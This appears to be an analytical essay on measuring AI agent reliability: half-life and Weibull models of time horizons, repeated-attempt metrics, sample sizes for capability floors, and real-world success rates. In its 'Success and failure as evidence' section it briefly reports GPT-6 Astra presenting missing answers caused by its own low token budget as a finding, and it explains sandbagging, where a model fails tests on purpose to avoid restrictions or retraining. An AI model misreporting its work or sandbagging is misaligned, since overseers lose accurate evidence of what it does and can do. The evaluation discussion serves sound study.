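An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 50% of 69-step tasks, 80% of 22-step tasks, and 99% of one-step tasks. Cutting its error rate to 0.1% per step makes all three lengths ten times longer, but the ratios between them stay the same.

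### Ord's half-life proposal

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance decays. That amount is the agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀:

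probability of success = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks. An agent that can do a day's work may therefore be unable to do two days' work, since a 50% chance of getting through one day becomes a 25% chance of getting through both.

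The horizon for any success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about 1/69. The 22-step and one-step tasks above gave the same ratios.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the same two kinds of curve on a collection of mathematics problems and got similar rankings and horizons. The curves differ more at high success rates, where they can be tested against three pairs of horizons from METR.

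| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |

The GPT-5 figures are the first METR published, which tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 comes from METR's March research note, where a correction for noise raised it by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes.

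All three predictions are too high, and the gap is widest for the newest model. Part of that gap probably comes from METR's choice of curve, since other reasonable curves can lower a 50% horizon by up to 35% and double an 80% horizon. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the prediction from the half-life would be an 80% horizon of 2 hours 30 minutes, and the estimate would be 2 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5 is further from the edge of METR's task suite, so its horizons should depend less on the choice of curve.

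In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

probability of success = (1/2)^((t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, close to the published 25.

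### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling curve of this shape, as Ord had already pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper. The curve therefore doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. In the invented example below, half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours.

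| Human time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Half-life model with T₅₀ = 1.5 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 63% | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| 1.5 h | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 h | 0% | 59% | 30% | 6% |

The failure rate within each task never changes. But hard tasks already cause failures at 20 minutes, which shortens the 80% horizon, while easy tasks still raise the average success rate at six hours. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty estimates show that METR's tasks do vary in this way.

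### Noticing and repairing errors

Agents can still complete a task after making a mistake if they repair it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps completes 37% of 100-step tasks if it repairs none of its errors, 61% if it repairs half, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten.

Ord took the half-life model's good fit as a sign that agents recover poorly from mistakes. But an agent that repairs a constant share of its errors also has a half-life, only a longer one, so the fit can't show that recovery is poor. Recovery changes the shape of the success curve if it gets better or worse during the task. The failure rate may fall if an agent writes tests early and catches more of its later mistakes, or rise if it builds on an undetected mistake that makes each later step harder. Direct evidence does suggest poor recovery, at least in desktop work, where XLANG Lab found that agents rarely corrected themselves.

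People seem to succeed at long tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant. In METR's original data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) Better error correction could explain the difference, but so could the mixture of stronger and weaker people in the sample.

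### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths are not enough to determine how the failure rate changes during a task. The usual horizon curves are compatible with a failure rate that rises during every task, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Repeated attempts add some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant during a task, two independent attempts are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a similar task twice as long. The length at which four attempts out of four succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data. That corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the failure rate rises during the task, whereas Hamilton's curve had suggested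 0.6, which means it falls. Agents are so consistent from one attempt to the next that much of the spread in their results must come from differences between tasks, and the apparent fall in the failure rate disappears once the calculation allows for those differences.

The rise is uncertain too. In Zhao's own reanalysis of METR's newer data, nine of ten leading models showed it when all tasks were included, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The calculation also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

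Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, and 48-step versions that began with the same 24 steps, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued. A second model was tested at 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the biggest cause, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen.

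These tasks show how badly a short test can predict performance on a longer one, though they were not agent tasks. If every block of 24 steps had been as reliable as the short task, Qwen would have completed about 76% of the 48-step chains, but Zhao's figures imply that it completed at most 22%. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a separate task, its error rate fell to about the short-task rate. This suggests splitting long work into parts where possible, but only if someone can verify the result each part passes to the next.

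### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Evaluators who repeat a task k times can report two very different rates. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent:

at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k attempts = p^k

Researchers usually write the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts as pass@k, and the probability that it succeeds in all k attempts as pass^k. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is only 32.8%.

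The at-least-once rate is useful when someone can easily identify the correct attempt and the failed ones do no harm. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes. A hotel whose agent changes live bookings needs the every-time rate, because a later success may not undo the damage from an earlier failure.

Neither formula works on a suite's average score, because the average may combine tasks the agent always passes with tasks it never passes. If the agent always passes eight tasks in ten and never passes the other two, both rates are 80% for any k. With an 80% average, the share of tasks passed five times out of five could be anywhere from 32.8% to 80%, so evaluators have to calculate both rates for each task before averaging.

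Evaluators also need a correction when they estimate the chance of passing all k of k attempts but have run each task more than k times. Suppose an agent passes six of eight attempts. There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight, and six of them contain only passes, so the estimate for five out of five is 6/56, or 11%. Raising the observed 75% pass rate to the fifth power would give 24%, but this method overestimates on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the corresponding estimate for at least one success in k attempts. Here it is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any set of five must therefore include a pass.

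### Why attempts at one task agree

Attempts at the same task share its instructions, its grader and the agent's gaps in knowledge. If an agent doesn't know a file format, it will probably fail every task that requires that format, however many times it tries. A broken grader has the same effect. This is why a model's runs at a given METR task so often all have the same result.

A task's general difficulty explains only part of this agreement between attempts. Nguyen and Fithian had to model the remaining correlation separately, because scores for agent ability and task difficulty do not capture how well a particular agent suits a particular task. Attempts could also agree because they ran at the same time on the same equipment. Zhao compared METR's attempts from the same batch with attempts from different batches and found no sign of this, though the test would usually have missed a small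 effect.

### Consistency in recent experiments

The largest recent experiment, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to software. A simulated customer holds back some facts until the agent asks for them. A program then checks the company's records, and the attempt fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra.

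| Model | Average success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Opus 5 had the same independent 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times out of 20 on 0.03% of them. It did so on nearly half, so its successes are concentrated in tasks it can do dependably. Its lead over Qwen grows from 15 percentage points on one attempt to 37 when all 20 must succeed. A company that chose by the single-attempt score would greatly underestimate the difference. Even 20 passes leave some doubt, since an agent with a true success rate of 86% on a task would pass all 20 attempts about one time in twenty.

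Qwen succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, but a company could benefit from this only if it could tell which attempts had succeeded. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts made valid changes to the records and ended normally, and that neither the agent's reply nor its tool calls revealed the failure.

Agents are more consistent on some tasks than on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that scores on the median task barely changed over repeated runs, while scores on a minority of tasks varied widely. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs, 12 passed every time. Measurements of consistency can also be unstable. Claude Sonnet's results varied on 25% of the tasks in one round of testing and on 46% in another, under the same configuration. The second round used a subset of the tasks in the first, but chance alone would not easily produce so large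 a difference.

Even three attempts per task can show how consistently an agent succeeds. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a suite of coding tasks, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one. In the "B-divert" category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a suite of analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts. In another category, GPT-6-astra either passed all three attempts at a task or failed all three, so running it again on those tasks would gain nothing.

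*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether a new prompt or scaffold makes an agent more dependable by comparing results on the same tasks before and after the change. Counting how many tasks are newly solved consistently, and how many no longer are, shows changes that an unchanged average could hide.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that the 80% horizons on METR's chart are about ten times too long, which would make them a poor substitute for repeated runs. The argument depends on whether "80% success at 30 minutes" describes a 30-minute task of average difficulty or one picked at random.

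Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing a 30-minute task of average difficulty. Half of all 30-minute tasks are two units of log-odds easier than that, and half are two units harder. The agent passes 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall. The overall rate is below 80% because an easier task can raise the agent's chance by at most 20 points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the 50% horizon is the same whether it refers to a task of average difficulty or to the pass rate across all tasks of that length.

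Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random task. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss thinks the random-task estimate is the right one to use for practical decisions, and METR's researchers agree.

They replied in the comments that METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, easy or hard, so the data already include the variation in difficulty, which flattens the curve. Moss conceded that METR's horizons had been wrongly described as applying to tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that they correspond exactly to random tasks either.

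A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss's results probably differ because the human times for some tasks are only estimates. If a task listed at 15 minutes really takes two hours, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard 15-minute task and so overestimates how much difficulty varies. Moss accepted that this could explain the difference, and added that estimates from the public data depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

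METR is more convincing than Moss about what its curve measures, and its later work suggests that its 80% horizons are too low, rather than too high as Moss argues. According to the March research note, noise in the human times lowers these horizons, perhaps by enough to justify raising them by 20%, although METR cannot rule out anything from no change to 50%. Published opinions still range from a tenth of METR's figure to twice that figure. Someone who needs 80% reliability on half-hour tasks would do better to run the agent on a varied sample of them and count the passes.

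### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Estimates of the 99% horizon depend heavily on the choice of curve. For GPT-5, the half-life model gives two minutes, while the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives seven seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull estimates are a twentieth of those from METR's logistic curve, although the two curves fit the data about equally well, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

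METR would have to measure such horizons directly, on tasks short enough that agents almost always pass. METR points out that it is harder to design very short tasks and to get reliable human times for them. Arithmetic supports METR's figure of 300 tasks per length group. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 300 only 5% of the time, so a perfect record would be fair evidence that the rate is higher. The tasks also have to be varied, because a narrow set could leave out the kind that the agent fails in use.

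Broken tasks would distort the measurement even more. If 2% of the tasks in every group were impossible to pass, METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar. Even if METR is right, how far the 99% horizon will lag behind the 50% horizon is hard to predict. The 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon under the half-life model, and about ten doublings after it under the Weibull curve. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, going from an agent that can do a task half the time to one that can do it 99% of the time would take about 22 months under the half-life model and three years under the Weibull curve.

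## Defining and testing a minimum capability level

METR publishes time horizons only for success rates up to 80%, so an organisation that needs an agent to succeed more often has to set its own standard and run its own test. Setting a minimum capability level means choosing the class of tasks, what counts as success, the required success rate, and how much confidence the test must provide.

### Four choices

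A finance department might set a minimum capability level for handling expense claims that take a person up to two hours. It might count a claim as a success only if every entry is right and the agent has changed nothing else, and require 95% confidence that the agent's success rate is at least 95%.

Each choice can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent passes 57 of 60 claims. Its observed rate is 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 88%, so it misses the department's floor but would meet one of 85%. If the department had counted partial credit as success, the agent might have passed all 60. And if all 60 claims were for hotel stays, the department would learn nothing about how the agent handles flights.

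The class of tasks has to be specific enough that someone can list the jobs in it and draw a random sample. "Claims filed last year" works well, but "office work" is too vague. The required success rate should depend on how much harm failures cause and how much work checking takes.

Testing at 95% confidence means that an agent whose true success rate is at or below the floor will pass at most 5% of the time. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that an agent that passed is good enough. But if nearly all the agents an organisation tests are poor, a large share of those that pass may be poor too.

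### How many successes a floor requires

The simplest test has no failures. An agent attempts n tasks drawn at random from the class, once each, and passes them all. If its true success rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this is pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

The agent meets a floor of r if the lower bound is above r. Solving for n gives

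n > ln 0.05 / ln r

To show with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above a floor of 95%, an agent needs 59 successes in a row, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4. If it fails some tasks, the lower bound is the true success rate at which an agent would do at least this well 5% of the time, and the test needs more tasks to reach the same floor.

| Required rate | Tasks with no failures | Tasks with one failure | Tasks with two failures |
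|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

For high success rates, dividing 3 by the permitted failure rate gives nearly the same answer as the first column. For example, 3/0.05 is 60 and 3/0.01 is 300. Cutting the permitted failure rate tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many tasks.

These numbers put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because only an agent that is too weak can wrongly pass. An ordinary 95% confidence interval splits that risk between its two ends, so Karmakar and Chatterjee, who required the lower end to reach 80%, used a slightly stricter test. With this kind of interval, the four flawless records would need to be 6, 17, 72 and 368 tasks long.

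Requiring a flawless record also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99% passes 59 tasks in a row only 55% of the time, so it would fail to demonstrate a 95% floor in almost half of all tests. A test of 124 tasks that allows two failures is about twice as long, but the same agent would pass it 87% of the time.

Evaluators have to fix the number of tasks and permitted failures before they start. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-task test. If its developer makes prompt changes that have no real effect and retests it on fresh tasks, the chance of at least one pass in three tests is 14%. Testing many agents and approving whichever one passes also raises the chance that an agent is approved by luck.

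### Passing at every difficulty level

A floor should apply separately to each difficulty level in the intended work. The agent passes only if

lower bound at level j > required rate at level j, for every relevant level j

The alternative is to compare one overall score with one required rate, but this lets successes on easy tasks offset failures on hard ones. In the invented example below, a department requires an 80% success rate and tests an agent on 120 expense claims.

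| Claims | Passed | Observed rate | Lower bound | Meets 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% | Yes |
| Complex | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% | No |
| All | 109 of 120 | 91% | 85% | Yes |

The overall score clears the floor with room to spare, although the agent fails half the complex claims.

Differences this large occur in practice, even within a single game. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting in SpireClimb, a test built on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. With an equal mix of the two settings, its average win rate would be 57.5%, so the agent would appear to meet a 50% floor.

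Offsetting makes sense only if a failed complex claim costs no more than a failed simple one and the mix of claims will stay the same. The department may then care only about the total number of failures. Few organisations can count on both conditions.

The department could instead approve the agent for simple claims only, since complex claims would then no longer be a relevant level. This works only if someone can tell the two apart before the agent starts. If one in ten claims labelled simple is actually complex, the expected success rate on claims with that label drops from 99% to about 94%.

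Requiring a pass at every level keeps a weak agent's chance of getting through at or below 5%, because an agent below the floor at any level has at most a 5% chance of passing that level's test. But the extra tests also make a strong agent more likely to fail. If each of three levels requires 59 successes in 59 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99% at every level would pass all three only 17% of the time. Allowing up to two failures in 124 tasks at each level raises this to 66%.

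### Repeated attempts count for less

The sample sizes above assume independent successes, and repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this. If an agent attempts each of m tasks k times, the results are worth about as much as

effective sample = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. Here ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree.

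Suppose an agent passes all six runs of each of ten tasks. If the runs were independent, 60 successes would be enough to support a floor of 95%. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample is only 60/5 = 12, which is too small to support a floor of 80%. Running the same tasks more often hardly helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by the correlation, which is 10/0.8 = 12.5.

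Evaluators also can't estimate the correlation ρ from a perfect record, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster and there are none. Unless they have results from similar tasks, they should assume that ρ is 1 and count each task once. A 95% floor then requires 59 different tasks, however many times the agent attempts each. Near-copies of one task share many of the same difficulties, so they should not count as different tasks.

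Repeated attempts are still useful if the minimum capability level requires consistency. A department could treat a claim as passed only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts, and then count claims as before.

### What published levels leave open

Several organisations have published capability levels for agents, or announced that an agent has reached one. Most describe the tasks in some detail but say little about the required success rate or confidence.

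*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, proposes tiers for six capabilities that users need from an agent: actuation (carrying out tasks), disambiguation, evaluation, personalisation, transparency and safety. It grades actuation by the complexity of the task and by how a user can give instructions. The instruction tiers start with settings chosen from a fixed list, move through a picture of the desired result, ordinary language and demonstrations, and end with any combination of these. At the second tier, for instance, a user might provide a screenshot of a desktop and have the agent arrange the icons to match.

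The tiers are progressive, so an agent at tier 4 must also do well on tests for tiers 1 to 3, in line with the rule that an agent has to pass at every level. But D'Oro and colleagues say only that the required score should be "appropriately high", and they leave it to others to build tests for particular applications. The order of the tiers is also partly an assumption. Language models handle written instructions (tier 3) well, but *OSWORLD 2.0* found them weak at the visual precision needed to match a screenshot (tier 2).

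The compendium by Lassiter and Bent collects more exact definitions of success. One measure, for agents that move through a building or a simulated world, multiplies each success by the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route taken. An agent that arrives after travelling twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. Another, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use a tool.

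Neither formula specifies a minimum score, and a single minimum would be ambiguous. A navigation score of 0.8 could come from an agent that always arrives but takes routes 25% too long, or from one that takes perfect routes when it arrives but fails to arrive in a fifth of cases. A tool score of 0.8 could mean that the agent misused a tool on 10% of occasions or ignored a better tool on 13%. Anyone setting a minimum would do better to require a success rate and separately limit wasted steps or misuse.

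Lassiter and Bent also describe a scale that sorts spatial tasks by physical size into centimetre, metre and kilometre levels. An agent trained for surgical stitching would fail at urban planning because the two require different spatial skills. The levels are categories, so an agent that reaches the kilometre level may not be competent at the centimetre level. Setting a minimum capability level for spatial tasks therefore requires a separate test at each scale.

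OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) states that the company has met its goal of having an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition covers the type of task and the human help available, but it doesn't give a success rate, so "can carry out" could mean succeeding once or almost every time.

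OpenAI's supporting data come from its researchers' use of coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the sessions by the time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half the successful sessions included at least one human intervention.

If more than half the successes involved an intervention, the agents' unaided success rate must have been below 50%, whatever the overall success rate. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, and help is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction. An organisation that wants to leave an agent alone with a day's work would need different evidence.

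The sessions were also not a random sample of research tasks, because researchers choose what to delegate and probably learn to avoid delegating tasks that agents fail at. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could raise or lower the published rates. The data are consistent with the claim that agents have become much more useful to researchers, but they can't establish a minimum capability level.

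The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges find its work at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. A client would still have to decide what rate is high enough.

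| Published level | Class of tasks | What counts as success | Required rate | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by D'Oro and colleagues | Described by example | Left to future tests | "Appropriately high" | Open |
| Metrics collected by Lassiter and Bent | One skill at a time | Exact formulas | Open | Open |
| Research intern, OpenAI | Well-defined research, up to a few days | Carrying out the task with human direction | Open | Open |
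| Remote Labor Index, Center for AI Safety | Freelance projects | As good as a paid professional's work | Open | Open |

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has one of the most concrete definitions of success. It tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it already applies to its employees.

In a small first attempt in February 2026, the senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and it failed every task. Epoch then built a larger test, which it first reported in October. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task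 and no human help.

Epoch scored each result against a list of requirements. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of them on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that automating a task would be acceptable only at a score of 100%. If an employee had submitted work that scored 65%, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

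The leading models fell short mainly on work that needed judgement and did better at coding and data analysis. The openly available models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to copy but included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

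On 17 November, Epoch published results for newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top score on such an index therefore does not show that a model meets a minimum capability level for this work.

The October test has 11 tasks, which are too few to confirm that an agent meets a high floor but enough to show that it doesn't. Even 11 passes would only support a success rate of at least 76%. Epoch would have accepted none of the leading agents' work as it stood, and an agent with a true success rate of 50% would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of failing all 11 tasks. The result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

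Agents have already met Epoch's standard on one kind of work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try "most of the time", and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch therefore made a real deployment decision using an informal minimum capability level. The required success rate seems low, perhaps because anyone can spot a bad chart and ask for another. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks when models master them, the remaining tasks will always make agents look further from replacing staff than they are.

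### Success and failure as evidence

If an agent passes a task, its model and scaffold can do that task under the test conditions. The main exceptions are a broken grader, a leaked answer or a reward hack, and a reviewer can check the transcript for all three. A failure has many more possible explanations, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

A poor scaffold can make an agent's score understate what its model can do. The Center for AI Safety ran Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with stronger scaffolding than earlier agents had. They scored 15.8%, 8.3% and 6.3%, all higher than any agent tested before them. Some of the earlier agents' failures may have come from their scaffolds, but the published rates don't show how much of the rise came from better scaffolding and how much from better models.

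A small budget can have the same effect. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Astra scores 72.6% on *OSWORLD 2.0* at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would cut off many of Sol's runs and make the gap between the models look much larger.

One failure in Epoch's October test was a mistake of this kind. GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a pilot experiment on other models, set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has enough tokens, losing 22% of its runs lowers its score to about 70%.

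A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it recognises the test and its training has led it to avoid restrictions or retraining. Evaluators can't tell sandbagging from inability by a low score alone, but they can look for signs of it, such as failures on easy tasks by a model that passes harder ones, or a sudden improvement after a little extra training. Not finding these signs is only weak evidence that the model was trying.

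### Separate tests for useful work and for danger

When testing whether an agent meets a minimum capability level, the reason for a failure often doesn't matter. If a company's scaffold loses half the agent's work, the same will happen in deployment, so the test should count it. Evaluators should therefore test the exact set-up the company will use, including its budget and the amount of human help. If the scaffold caused a failure, the company can use the result to decide what to repair, but it can't count the agent as capable until the repaired version has passed.

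A danger threshold requires the opposite approach, called elicitation, in which evaluators look for the strongest performance they can get from the model. A determined attacker can improve the scaffold, spend more, correct the agent along the way and try again after a failure, so a low score from a basic set-up is weak evidence of what the model could do for them.

The two tests can give very different results for the same agent and tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the number of business tasks that Qwen3.8-27B passed at least once was about eight times the number it passed every time. If the tasks had been steps in a cyberattack, and an attacker could easily see which attempts had worked, one success on each would have been enough.

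To show that a model is below a danger threshold, evaluators need an upper confidence bound. The arithmetic is the same as for a floor, with successes and failures exchanged, so 59 failures in a row support a success rate below 5%. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a chance of at most 5% across all 100 attempts, evaluators would need 5,841 straight failures. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome, so an attacker would usually gain less from repetition than this, and evaluators would learn less. Even a test that long would cover only the scaffolds the evaluators had tried.

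| | Floor for useful work | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The one that will be used | The strongest that evaluators can build |
| Attempts | As many as the user will make | Many, with the best result kept |
| Human help | Only what users will provide | As much as an attacker could provide |
| Bound to compare | Lower bound above the required rate | Upper bound below the dangerous rate |
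| If the result is unclear | The agent has not qualified | The danger remains possible |

Because failures are weak evidence of safety, a developer may have to act before it is sure that a model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it restricted Astra to higher-security research environments on preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities. A minimum capability level for deployment requires stronger evidence. For example, a finance department would need more than preliminary evidence that Astra could file expense claims before using it for that task.

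## Whether graded test results carry over to real work

An organisation can test an agent on a random sample of its own jobs to learn how often the agent succeeds at them. If it relies on published results instead, it has to assume that success on two-hour test tasks, for example, predicts success on two-hour jobs. Internal figures from OpenAI and Google now allow a rough check of that assumption. They suggest that agents succeed less often on real work than on test tasks of the same length, though the companies measure both length and success differently from the test designers.

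### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a second report on how its researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

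These are jobs that researchers wanted done, so most had no program to score the result. OpenAI may again have relied on an AI classifier and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, as it did for its September report. If so, and if a fifth of all sessions were uncertain, the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

The measure is strict because it counts only unassisted successes. If a researcher interrupts an agent to save time, the run counts as a failure even though the agent might have succeeded alone. If a tenth of the runs counted as failures would have succeeded without interruption, the October rate would be 51% instead of 46%.

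Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate could raise the overall success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work. If monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so the improvement could come from better agents, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

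People may also delegate harder work as they come to trust agents, which would hide some of the agents' progress. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This measures what users attempted, not how often the agent succeeded. OpenAI calculates its rates within fixed ranges of task length, so a shift towards longer tasks would not affect them much, but a shift towards harder tasks of the same length would.

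### The horizons these rates imply

The formula for METR's curve can convert OpenAI's success rates into time horizons. The calculation assumes that every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its group, about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one. In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer, a drop of 0.46 when the length doubled. Following that slope back to even odds gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes.

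| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's recent figure of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved because success rates improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. METR has warned about the same effect in its own data.

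The 50% figures are fairly well supported because they are close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured. The 80% figures have much weaker support because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks about a tenth as long.

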